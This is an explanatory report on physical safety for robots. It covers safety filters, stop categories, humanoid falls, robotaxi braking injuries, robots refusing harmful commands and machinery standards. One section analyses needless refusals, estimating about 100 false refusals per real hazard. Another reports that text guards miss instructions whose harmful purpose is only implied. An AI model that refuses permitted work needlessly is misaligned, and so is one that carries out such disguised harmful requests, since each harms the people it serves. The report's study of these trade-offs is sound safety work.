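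CORE, the system that infers where a robot must not go, applies this idea to mobile robots. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. First, a vision-language model uses the camera image to write rules with four relations: on, near, around and between. It might forbid the area around a wet-floor sign or between two traffic cones. Next, another network finds these objects in the image, and the software marks the forbidden areas on a floor map with 20-centimetre squares. Finally, a control barrier function keeps the robot out of these areas. With the function's constant set to 0.25, the robot may approach a boundary one metre away at no more than 0.25 metres a second.

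In the 30 trials on the four-legged robot, CORE prevented 13 of 15 attempts to enter a forbidden area and allowed 13 of 15 safe trips. A filter that only avoided obstacles allowed every safe trip but prevented none of the violations, because a robot can physically walk between two cones. One of CORE's four failures came from an overly cautious rule, and the other three came from mistakes in recognising or locating things.

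In simulations, CORE prevented 28 of 30 violations, while a version that had to write its rules before the trip, without seeing the scene, prevented 5. When CORE failed to interpret a scene, the model recognised a hazard too late.

The model takes an average of 4.1 seconds to produce its rules. A robot walking at 1 metre a second covers about 4 metres in that time, so CORE can keep it away from a wet floor but can't react to a child running out from behind a sofa. Ravichandran and colleagues found that leaving out the model's written reasoning cut the delay to 2.8 seconds but also reduced the model's accuracy in identifying safe areas from 91% to 61%.

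They calculate that at least 90% of trips will stay out of forbidden areas. This assumes that the robot starts at least 4 metres from any hazard it hasn't detected, that the vision-language model is as reliable in new places as its tests suggest, and that new images never cause the robot's current position to be marked as forbidden. Even then, up to one trip in ten could enter a forbidden area, which is far more often than the limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours that engineers usually set for industrial robots.

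### What can a filter guarantee?

A mathematical proof can show that a filter will never let a robot cross a boundary, but only under certain conditions. The boundary has to enclose the situations that are actually harmful. The robot needs an accurate estimate of where the person is, or at least a limit on how wrong that estimate could be, and its model of how it and its surroundings move must be accurate enough. The robot has to start in a state from which it can still avoid the harm, and its motors have to be strong enough to do so. The filter has to check every command in time, and no other software can be allowed to bypass it.

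In the door example, the filter needs a barrier for the hinge gap as well as one for the arm, and it works only if the robot detects the fingers. But with the proof, engineers no longer have to test every command that a learned task controller might send, so they can concentrate on whether the robot detects people and hazards correctly.

Adding more filters doesn't always help, because they can conflict and leave the robot with no permitted command. One filter may require a robot to brake hard to avoid a person, while another requires it to brake gently so that it doesn't spill hot coffee on them. CORE always permits at least one command because its model assumes that the robot can always stand still, but standing still is not safe for many robots.

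### When a stop causes the harm

In one experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. When the software took the liquid into account, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5 degrees. A person walking towards the robot covers another 22 centimetres in the extra 0.14 seconds, so a robot with a full cup needs to react to people sooner than one with an empty cup.

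Cutting the power can be worse than braking. A gripper that needs power to hold a pan will drop it when the power is cut. Engineers can fit a spring that keeps the gripper closed, but the spring will also hold it closed on a trapped finger. Setting the pan down first is safer, as long as the robot still has power and somewhere to put it.

A robot that stops a door on a child's fingers has to open it again, or the door may keep squeezing them. Three centimetres from the hinge, opening the door from 20 to 25 degrees widens the gap from 1.0 to 1.3 centimetres, enough to free a finger one centimetre thick. But a robot that has been pushing the door with an open hand can't pull it back. It would have to hold the handle from the start, so engineers need to plan the reversal before the robot begins to push.

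### The standard kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They differ in what happens to the power, which matters a great deal for a robot that is balancing or has trapped someone:

| Stop | Power to the motors | Standing humanoid | Arm that has trapped a finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Cut immediately | Falls | Brakes usually lock, so the finger stays trapped |
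| Category 1 | Cut once the robot has stopped | Can sit or kneel first | Same, unless the arm reverses before the power goes off |
| Category 2 | Stays on | Can keep balancing | Stays trapped, but the arm can still reverse |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the motors' power off. This protects people from a robot whose control software has failed, which might start moving again if its motors still had power. Category 0 is the simplest and depends least on software, so it suits a bolted-down arm with brakes. A balancing robot needs working motors and software to stop safely, and either may have failed.

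None of the three categories requires a robot to release someone, so engineers have to add a reversing movement, as the makers of garage doors do.

### A humanoid that sits down

Agility Robotics, an American company that makes a humanoid called Digit, learned that a safety device can itself make a robot fall. The company's *Built for the Real World* says that an earlier Digit relied on a safety controller outside its body and fell over if it had trouble communicating with the controller. Agility later put a safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which, according to The Robot Report, keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down. Even so, every Digit working for a customer stayed behind barriers.

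The company's next model, Digit 5, came out in September 2026 and is designed to work near people without barriers. When it detects someone, it can move out of the way, stop or sit down. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). The robot also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves.

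Sitting down makes sense because a humanoid then has less far to fall and is much less likely to topple, since it no longer has to balance on its feet. Suppose a 70-kilogram humanoid is standing with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. If it topples until its centre of mass is at 0.1 metres, it releases about 550 joules, enough to injure someone badly. If it first sits down and lowers its centre of mass to 0.4 metres, the same fall to 0.1 metres releases only about 200 joules.

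But sitting down can take longer than stopping. If it takes a humanoid two seconds rather than one, a person walking towards it covers 3.2 metres in that time rather than 1.6. The robot therefore has to detect people from much further away, and check that no child is behind it before it sits. If someone appears at close range, standing still may be its best option.

Agility's promotional video shows Digit 5 dropping to its knees as someone comes round a corner, but one staged scene can't show how often the robot would miss a person. The company's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). This is about 2% of the three million hours needed to demonstrate the usual industrial failure limit through testing alone. Earlier Digits also had to work behind barriers, so the hours are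 weak evidence of how well Digit 5 detects people. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer used to detect people, says the two companies will check the system against safety standards before a third party gives final certification.

Claims Journal says that humanoids with legs are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels. A wheeled robot with a low, heavy base can lose power without falling over, so a company that doesn't need legs can avoid the risk of a fall by using wheels. Legs are more useful on stairs, but it is also much harder for a robot to sit down there.

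### The cost of braking too hard

A sudden stop can injure the people inside a car. Sudden braking or swerving by Waymo and Zoox cars caused at least 24 injuries to test drivers in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. The figures come from OSHA records obtained by the news site TechCrunch.

Some of these stops seem to have been false alarms. In Phoenix, a driver missed more than 150 days of work after a Waymo car braked for no known reason, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Zoox drivers described cars braking for debris that wasn't there. Other cars braked abruptly because an internal fault had shut down the whole automated system. This response is meant to be safe, but at high speed it can hurt the driver.

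Hard braking can also be the right decision. One Waymo car stopped so sharply for children in its path that the driver needed 175 days off work. Injuring the driver is clearly better than killing a child, but we can't tell whether a gentler stop would have been enough without knowing the distances.

Waymo says safety is its main priority. Zoox says hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the reported injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles driven in testing. Neither reply shows how many of the stops were needed. The injury records cover only employees, so they don't show how often passengers are hurt. SlashGear reports that Zoox test drivers said the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

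Making a car slower to react would reduce these injuries but could kill someone outside it. Uber built a one-second delay before braking into its car in Tempe to avoid false alarms. Carrying on is not a safe default either. A Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath it.

A better compromise is to slow down gently while the evidence is uncertain. Take a car travelling at 20 metres a second that detects a possible person 50 metres ahead and needs one second to be sure. If it keeps its speed during that second, it has 30 metres left and must then brake at 6.7 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared while it checks, it has 31 metres left and must then brake at only 5.2 metres per second squared. If nobody is there, the people inside have felt a mild slowdown instead of an emergency stop.

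## Will a robot refuse an instruction that would hurt someone?

A safety filter can stop a door that is already moving, but a child's fingers are safer if the robot never starts to push. A robot can recognize some harmful instructions from the words alone, such as an instruction to stab someone. But "close the door" is harmless unless someone's fingers are in the hinge gap, so the robot has to check the scene to know whether to refuse.

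Many learned models that control robots can't refuse a harmful instruction by default. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, point out that the vision-language-action models they studied produce only movements. These models can't turn down a request in words, as a chat model can. They would have to refuse by commanding no movement, and hardly anyone trains them to do that. Any refusal therefore has to come from special training or from other software.

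### Conditions for accepting a command

Engineers can write this decision as explicit rules. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions a robot should check before it accepts a command. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. Its role must oblige it to obey the person giving the command, and the action must not break an ethical or social rule. Most earlier robots that could decline commands did so only because they lacked the knowledge or the ability. If an owner tells a capable household robot to close a door on a child's fingers, only the rule against harm gives it a reason to refuse.

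In Briggs and Scheutz's software, a robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to pursue it and no permission to leave it undone. An action is unsafe if it could harm anyone, including the robot. The robot always has permission not to do something unsafe, so it refuses unsafe orders no matter who gives them.

In one demonstration, a Nao, a small humanoid robot, stood at the edge of a table. It sat down and stood up on command. When the operator told it to walk forward, it first accepted the goal because nothing in its records indicated that walking was unsafe. But its walking routine began with a sonar check, which found no surface ahead, so the robot declined, gave that as its reason, and recorded the missing surface. When the operator repeated the command, the robot's rules classed walking as unsafe, and it refused without starting the routine.

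The operator then promised to catch the robot. The software treated this as an exception to the rule, and at the next command the robot walked forward.

The robot accepted the operator's promise to catch it without checking whether the operator was close enough to do so. That may be acceptable when only the robot can get hurt. But if someone tells a household robot that a child has moved her hand out of the door, the robot should look before it pushes the door.

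The demonstration worked because the researchers had written a rule for this one hazard, linking a missing surface to a possible fall. A door would need its own rule about hinge gaps, and a kitchen would need many more. The word "possibly" is also a problem, since almost any movement could possibly harm someone. Briggs and Scheutz present their examples as proofs of concept and leave systematic tests to later work.

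### Robot models that don't stay still

Learned models might detect hazards that nobody has written rules for. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSHACKLES*, tested 13 such models on scenes where the robot should refuse to act. The researchers couldn't film robots injuring people, so they used an image-editing model to add hazards to images from DROID, a public collection of real robot recordings. Some scenes had a blade near a person and an instruction to do harm. In others the instruction sounded innocent, but following it could start a fire, give someone a shock, flood a floor or knock something off a table.

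Each model received an image and an instruction and predicted the robot's next movements, but no real robot moved. The researchers counted a response as safe only if the predicted movement was almost zero, below 0.01 in each of six dimensions at every step.

Ten of the 13 models predicted movement in every hazardous scene. The other three did so in 99.92%, 98.92% and 95.67% of scenes.

Yin and colleagues then trained one model, World Guidance (WoG), to stay still when there was a hazard. They used 6,000 ordinary recordings, from which it learned the original movements, and 6,000 hazardous clips, for which the correct answer was no movement. They tested it on 1,200 other hazardous scenes, 200 of each type. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which it moved:

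| Hazard | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human hand near a blade | 96.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole person near a blade | 100 | 8.5 |
| Fire | 97.5 | 14.0 |
| Electric shock | 100 | 8.5 |
| Overflowing water | 100 | 8.5 |
| Falling object | 99.5 | 18.0 |
| **Average** | **98.92** | **9.67** |

The trained model did best when a hand was visible and worst with falling objects, where it had to judge how close something was to an edge and what a push would do. None of the categories covers clamping, so the 0.5% for hands is weak evidence of how the model would handle a door closing on someone's fingers.

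Training also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. On one set of simulated tasks, its average success rate fell from 73.7% to 64.1%. Its success rate fell from 92.7% to 74.7% for picking up a can, but rose from 50.9% to 63.0% for opening and closing drawers. On another simulated robot, its success rate fell from 46.9% to 43.8%.

### What did the trained model learn?

The test counted any movement as unsafe, even a helpful one. A robot would have failed for moving the blade away from the hand, pushing a glass back from the edge of a table or backing off. So the figure of 100% for ten models doesn't show that they would have hurt someone every time.

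The models were also trained on demonstrations in which robots carry out tasks, so little in their training would lead them to predict stillness. Even small random movements would fail the test. WoG predicts 16 steps at a time, so 96 numbers all have to stay below 0.01. If each had a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the rest, the model would pass about once in 25,000 scenes. The results are good evidence that these models have no working way to refuse, but much weaker evidence about whether they recognise danger.

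The improvement after training is also hard to interpret. Every hazardous image had been edited and every safe one was an unedited recording, so WoG may have learned to spot signs of editing. The hazardous clips came with different instructions too, and WoG may have learned to react to those.

The differences between hazards don't show whether a model understands danger or only detects editing. A model that understood danger might recognise a blade beside a hand more easily than a glass near an edge. But adding a hand and a blade changes more of the image than moving a glass does, so a model that only detected editing could produce the same pattern.

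Researchers could test this by using the same editor to make harmless changes, such as putting a spoon beside a hand. A model that stays still for the spoon has probably learned the wrong lesson. Yin and colleagues report no test of this kind. All 1,200 of their test scenes are hazardous, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The trained model does still move, since it completes most of the tasks in the first simulated set, but those scenes don't show whether it would wrongly refuse to pick up a knife in an empty kitchen.

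HazardArena, another benchmark, partly addresses this problem by pairing each unsafe task with a safe one that needs the same movement. Karne and Balaji report that the models tested on it carried out both. This is better evidence that current models ignore danger, because a model that could tell the two scenes apart could have carried out only the safe task.

### When the harm lies in the purpose

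An ordinary task in an ordinary scene can be part of a plan to hurt someone. Karne and Balaji studied this in October 2026 with five simulated kitchen tasks. They kept the task, the objects and the scene the same and changed only the reason given for the request. Some reasons were harmless, while others implied harm, stated it as a fact or announced it bluntly.

They tested the robot model π0.5 along with three text guards, which are separate programs that read an instruction and flag it if it seems harmful. Human volunteers judged a sample of the same instructions. The table gives percentages:

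| | Harmless reason | Harm implied | Harm stated | Harm announced bluntly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 completed the task | 97 | 95 | 97 | 95 |
| Llama Guard 3 flagged it | 0 | 6 | 33 | 92 |
| WildGuard flagged it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Qwen3Guard flagged it | 0 | 0 | 2 | 94 |
| People judged it harmful | 10 | 82 | 96 | 100 |

The robot model did the task whatever its purpose. The guards caught almost all of the blunt requests but very few of the implied ones, although people recognised most of the implied ones. Developers built these guards for chat, where people usually state the goal of a harmful request.

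A second robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, failed every time the instruction included a reason, whether the reason was harmful or harmless. It had learned one fixed instruction for each task and couldn't handle an extra sentence. A test that used only harmful requests would have scored it as perfectly safe.

Making the guards more sensitive helped, but it also caused more false alarms. When Karne and Balaji adjusted them to flag 1% to 3% of harmless robot instructions, 50% to 90% of the runs with implied harm still ended with the task done and no warning. To bring that share below 50% for most of the guards, they had to accept false alarms on about 10% of harmless instructions.

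Another test used simple classifiers to detect harmful intent from activity inside the models. The classifiers separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly in the language models from which the robot models were built, but did worse after robot training, especially when the harm was implied. Robot training may therefore erase some of a model's information about harm, or store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Differences in vocabulary may also explain part of the classifiers' success on the original language models, because a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well.

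The study covers one simulated kitchen and two models, but it shows why checking an instruction's wording and checking the scene can't replace each other. However carefully a robot reads "close the door", it can't tell from the words that the child's fingers are in the way. A camera can't show why someone wants an ordinary chore done, and Karne and Balaji doubt that a monitor that can see the scene would catch harm that depends on that reason.

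### A planner that can say no

Some robots have a separate planner above the model that produces the movements. In Google DeepMind's system, released in July 2026, the planner is a vision-language model called Gemini Robotics ER 2. It talks to people, breaks a task into steps and passes each step to a vision-language-action model. The planner can refuse an instruction in words, and it can withhold a dangerous step from the action model.

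Google DeepMind developed the ASIMOV series of benchmarks to test this kind of judgement. The original tests whether a model can tell safe situations from unsafe ones, without having it carry out any actions. Tsai and colleagues note that its scenarios come from real scenes and hospital injury reports. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, describes the second version, which covers common-sense facts such as that a box may be too heavy to lift, or that a child shouldn't be handed hot coffee.

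The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with the new planner. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether a planner refuses unsafe steps, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. These tasks are closer to what a household robot has to do than labelling a scene as safe or unsafe.

Google's launch announcements give no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic. They do give results for two other safety tests, one on following safety instructions and one on detecting people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces the percentages from Google's chart:

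| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4 | 83.4 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2 | 51.1 |

ER 1.6 was only a few months old, so planners are improving fast. Google had built it for robots, but it did worse on both tests than the general-purpose models, which shows that a newer or more specialised model isn't necessarily safer.

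Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person was near and let it resume only once the area was clear. But a score of 93% means seven errors in every hundred cases, and it doesn't show how many were missed people and how many were false alarms. They also measured how accurately the planner could find when something happens in a video. Its average error was 0.96 seconds. A door swinging at 40 degrees a second moves 38 degrees in that time, so this model too is best used before the robot starts to push.

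The planner's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on Google's robotics models for safety-critical work, including work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

Other researchers add a separate safety layer to whatever model runs the robot. *LEASH* (2026) describes such a layer for robots controlled by general-purpose AI models. The layer reduced risk on the paper's benchmark of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. The owner can keep the layer when a better planner comes out, though it still has to recognise the hazard.

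### A hundred needless refusals for each real hazard

Suppose a household robot performs 200 actions a day, one action in 10,000 is hazardous, and the robot wrongly refuses 1% of safe actions. It would then encounter a hazard about once every 50 days and refuse a safe action about twice a day, which amounts to about 100 needless refusals for every hazard.

It seems the robot should refuse even though any given refusal is about 99% likely to be a mistake. If each needless refusal wastes 30 seconds, the owner loses 50 minutes for each real hazard, and most parents would give up far more time than that to save a child's finger.

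After a hundred false warnings, an owner may tell the robot to carry on without checking for a hazard first. If the owner overrules 19 out of 20 refusals like this, even a robot that recognises every hazard prevents only one in 20 of them. An owner who switches the refusals off altogether, as happens with robot arms that stop at every light touch, gets no protection.

A more sensitive text guard would add to the needless refusals. If the owner gives 20 instructions a day and the guard wrongly flags 10% of them, the robot would refuse two more harmless instructions a day.

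A less cautious robot would annoy its owner less but miss more hazards. It is often better for the robot to check again before refusing. Suppose it takes a second look from another angle whenever it first detects a problem, and this clears 95% of the false alarms. The owner then gets about five needless refusals for each real hazard instead of 100. If each second look takes five seconds, the robot spends about ten seconds a day on them.

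The second look will sometimes dismiss a real hazard too. If it dismisses one real hazard in 20, the robot loses 5% of its protection, which may be far less than it would lose if its owner stopped listening to its warnings. But the second look has to provide new information, because a model often repeats its mistakes on the same image.

The right level of caution also depends on the action. Many false alarms are acceptable when a robot closes doors in a house with a toddler, because it does this only a few times a day and an injury would be serious. If the robot were equally cautious about putting away spoons, the false alarms would make it useless.

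### Looking, asking and warning

As with the lamp cord, a robot that is unsure whether an instruction is safe can look again, make a small test movement or ask. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that plan for themselves, recommends all three but adds that the value of asking has to be weighed against the delay and the burden on people.

Looking again is usually the best choice when the robot can do it safely, because it bothers nobody. Asking is more useful when a person knows something the robot can't sense. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a hot glass, which can look almost the same as a cold one. A robot without a temperature sensor could ask whether the glass has just come out of the oven before handing it to someone.

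A person's answer is only as reliable as their knowledge of the situation. An owner who calls from the next room that the door is clear may be guessing. Rather than asking whether the door is clear, the robot could ask whether the owner can see the hinge side, which makes it harder to say yes out of habit.

A warning works well for adults who can hear it and move. A robot that announces it is about to close the door and then waits gives them time to take their hands away. A toddler may not understand the warning, so the robot still has to check that the gap is empty.

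Sometimes the robot can do most of what the person wants. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a robot ordered to carry a drink at an unsafe speed should limit its speed or refuse. Limiting the speed will annoy the owner less, because the drink still arrives.

A robot that is partway through a task may have to put down what it is holding before it can safely refuse to continue, but the RoboShackles test would count only stillness as a success. Tsai and colleagues use the term "safe non-completion" for cases like this, where the robot abandons the task but keeps people safe. They want tests to distinguish such cases from both harmful failures and needless refusals.

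A robot that pauses a task also has to check again before it resumes. The hinge gap may have been empty when the owner first asked the robot to close the door, but a child could have come to the door while the robot was answering the phone.

### Who may overrule the robot?

People need a way to overrule a robot that sometimes refuses wrongly. If it refused to open a door during a fire because someone was standing behind the door, the people inside could die. But if anyone could overrule the robot by repeating the command, its refusals wouldn't protect anyone.

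Briggs and Scheutz's software gives people different levels of authority. A supervisor can give the robot ordinary goals, but only an administrator can give it certain others. A household robot could do the same, so that a visitor could ask it to fetch a cup but couldn't switch off its check for hands.

Tsai and colleagues argue that a homeowner's restriction, a guest's request and a warning label shouldn't carry equal weight just because they all reach the robot as language. If the owner bars the robot from a room and a guest asks it to fetch something from there, the rule should still apply. Exceptions should also be narrow, so that permission to enter one room doesn't weaken the robot's other protections.

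Current vision-language-action models generally can't distinguish safety requirements from task instructions. Tsai and colleagues say that putting a safety rule at the start of the prompt isn't enough, because later requests can override it. They propose giving the model its safety requirements and its task through separate inputs, with a check outside the model on who may change the requirements. Nobody yet knows whether a model would still treat the two inputs differently after further training or in a long conversation.

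The owner may decide to risk breaking their own pitcher, and the robot can reasonably accept that. But if the owner says there is no hand in the door, the robot should still check, because the owner's authority doesn't make the statement true. The owner also can't accept the risk of crushed fingers on a child's behalf.

The garage-door button that a person has to hold down is a sensible model for an override. When a household robot can't see the hinge gap, it could close the door only while an adult who can see both sides clearly holds down a similar button, so someone would be watching whenever the door moved.

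A person should need much less authority to stop a robot than to tell it to continue. A guest or a child may notice trapped fingers before the owner does, and the robot shouldn't have to identify who is shouting before it reacts. Children will sometimes stop it for fun, but that does far less harm than a robot ignoring a real shout.

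## What do safety rules require robots to sense and foresee?

Machine-safety rules mostly require the designer, not the robot, to foresee harm. Before selling a robot, its maker has to list the ways it could hurt someone and reduce each risk to an acceptable level. The list has to cover the robot's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as mistakes and shortcuts that a designer could expect. For example, a technician might bypass an interlock to watch a robot run, or a child might climb over a cordon to touch one. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, added reasonably foreseeable misuse to its scope in 2025.

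A robot has to detect people when keeping them safe depends on knowing where they are. If a factory removes the fence around a robot and relies on a protective separation distance, something has to measure that distance. Designers can often deal with a hazard without giving the robot any sensors, for example by fencing the robot in or making it weaker.

### How designers look for hazards

*Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual safety procedure and argues that it is not enough for a robot in a home. Engineers break the robot's job into simple steps and ask what could go wrong at each one. They estimate how bad the result would be and how often it would happen, then put the risk in one of four classes, from intolerable to negligible. Risks in the two worst classes need a safety requirement, such as an extra sensor, padding or a lower speed. If that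 doesn't reduce the risk enough, the engineers may have to redesign part of the robot or remove the function.

This works well in factories, where engineers can also simplify the robot's surroundings. Homes are more varied, and few people would rearrange theirs to suit a robot. Woodman and colleagues believe that no existing method guarantees finding every hazard of a personal robot. None of the systematic methods they examined would have identified the hazards of a user in rain-soaked clothes, such as water dripping onto a smooth floor, which could make the robot's wheels slip.

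To find more hazards, they considered a factory floor, a restaurant and a home, and wrote a checklist. The extract they print includes rugs that may make wheels slip, deaf people who may not hear instructions, and children who may not understand them. It lists doorways as something the robot has to recognise and drive through. The entries for doorways and children don't mention fingers caught in a hinge gap, which gives some support to the argument that such lists are incomplete.

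A list of combinations of objects and actions can grow quickly. Suppose a home contains 50 kinds of object and a robot can do 10 things with them. There are 1,225 pairs of objects, such as the lamp and the pitcher, so a list of every pair with every action would have 12,250 entries. With three objects at a time, it would have 196,000.

One general rule, such as never closing a gap on a body part, covers many combinations, so designers don't need a separate entry for each. But to follow a general rule like this, the robot has to recognise for itself that a particular gap is closing and that a hand is in it.

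### Checking for hazards while the robot runs

Woodman and colleagues therefore propose a safety layer that checks the robot's situation as it works. Engineers turn the safety requirements that software can enforce into rules that restrict the motors, and the task software can't override these rules. For example, a rule can make the robot slow down when it is carrying something and detects a person, but software can't enforce a requirement to add padding.

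Each detection comes with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the engineers set the confidence a rule needs according to the risk, which they calculate by multiplying a weight for the severity of the harm by a weight for who or what is at risk. In the carrying example, the result is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A rule that lets the robot move needs a confidence of at least 0.75. A rule that restricts the robot needs only 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the robot slows down even if it is only 25% sure that someone is there.

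The layer also has a simple memory. Once it detects a person, it can keep treating them as present for a set time, even if it loses track of them as the Cruise robotaxi lost track of a pedestrian.

The researchers tested the layer on a simulated robot that moved objects, and introduced faults into its sensors and control software. They report that the layer consistently identified and handled the faults. Its rules still come from the designers' list of hazards, so it can respond when a listed hazard appears at an unexpected moment but can't identify an unlisted one.

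Blum, Winfield and Hafner make the same argument for their consequence engine, which can find some unlisted hazards by simulation. A vision-language model might even recognise hazards that nobody has written into a rule or a simulator.

The main objection to such a model is that it is much harder to verify than a written rule. Woodman and colleagues note that learned controllers can seem effective, but that engineers struggle to describe clearly how they work for a safety analysis. An engineer can read a written rule and test it on either side of its limit, but can't do this with a neural network.

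Engineers know what their written rules will do, but not whether they have written enough of them. A learned model may cover more hazards but fail unpredictably. A sensible compromise is to let the learned model add restrictions but never lift one imposed by a written rule, much as an uncertified camera can back up a certified scanner. Protection against hazards the rules don't list would still depend on a model that nobody has fully verified.

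### Which standard covers which robot?

The standards divide robots partly by where they work, so the same machine can fall under one standard in a warehouse and another in a living room:

| Standard | Robots it covers | Main exclusions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Consumer products, service robots for the public, mobile platforms | Published |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that must actively balance | Published |
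| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Industrial robots | Published; new edition in approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance | Homes and other non-industrial places | Committee draft in June 2026 |

ISO 10218 doesn't apply where the public, people of all ages or adults who aren't working are expected to have access (ISO, 2025). It covers an arm that assembles engines, but probably not the same arm serving drinks to customers in a café.

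ISO 13482 is the closest match for a household robot. ISO (2014) wrote it mainly for mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. It is meant to protect users of any age or ability, and Tsai and colleagues note that it also considers harm to pets and property where relevant. Makers can reduce a risk through the robot's design, protective measures or instructions to the user, so detecting people is one option among several.

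The British standards body BSI explains that the market for service robots was still young in 2014, so the standard's writers had little real-world experience and paid too little attention to the hazards of particular types of robot. The new edition will cover service robots for personal and commercial use. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a final draft awaiting formal approval.

The standard for driverless trucks doesn't cover a humanoid walking around a factory, because it excludes robots that must balance. ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, as BSI points out in the case for a new standard. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. A committee was still reviewing the draft in June 2026. Agility released Digit 5, which is designed to work near people without barriers, three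 months later.

Even when ISO finishes this standard, it will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also won't cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control.

The United States divides its standards in much the same way. It has adopted ISO 10218 as a national standard, according to The Robot Report. A separate series, R15.08, is for industrial mobile robots. The third part of R15.08, from 2026, sets out what companies that use these robots must do to operate them safely, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. Neither standard is for robots in homes.

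### Europe's rules for learned safety components

A standard is usually voluntary, but following one can have legal effect. In the European Union (EU), authorities presume that a machine meets the law's requirements if its manufacturer follows a standard they have recognised for this purpose.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the European Union's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The Northern Ireland Assembly gives the same date for Northern Ireland, where the regulation also applies.

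The regulation still leaves much of the foresight to designers, even when the machine can learn. It requires them to adapt the controls to the foreseeable characteristics of the people operating the machine, even for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", according to an excerpt on the compliance website Certifico.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* is stricter about learned components that perform safety functions. It lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess, including safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. A camera system that stops the machine for people, and keeps learning to recognise them, seems to qualify. A network that stops learning before it goes on sale can miss a child just as easily, but whether it would qualify is less clear from this wording.

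The EU's AI Act would have added further duties for such systems, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* moved these duties into machinery law. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements for machines, which must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, keeping logs and reporting serious incidents.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether this weakens protection. EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change should spare manufacturers from having the same safety component assessed under two laws. It says that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

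Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the change leaves workers facing uncertainty until 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, but the system doesn't recognise the person and the forklift doesn't brake. The forklift has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

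Their concern about records is well founded, since the family of the girl kicked at the Xiangyang science museum asked for the robot's logs and never got them. Their complaint about the delay is weaker, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for such products are due to start on the same day in August 2028. Leaving machinery under that act would not have protected people sooner. From January 2027 until then, the machinery regulation's general safety requirements will apply. The larger risk is that the Commission finishes late or writes weaker rules.

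### China's standards for humanoids

China is writing rules specifically for humanoid robots. Manufacturers there shipped about 17,000 of them in 2025, according to Economic Information Daily's *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (2026). Yu Xiuming, of a national institute for electronics standards, told the newspaper that the hazards include collisions with the robots' limbs and loss of control.

The first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general requirements, perception, decision-making, movement, handling objects and testing in simulation. At least the parts on movement and handling are voluntary, according to *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026), from the financial news site 金融界.

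Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second for a humanoid near people. Under the same standards, a humanoid should also be able to walk at 1 metre a second or faster on level ground. To use its full speed and still follow the recommendation, it has to detect when someone is near.

A slow-moving humanoid is still dangerous if it falls. A 70-kilogram humanoid walking at 0.5 metres a second has less than 9 joules of kinetic energy, about a sixtieth of what it can release by toppling over.

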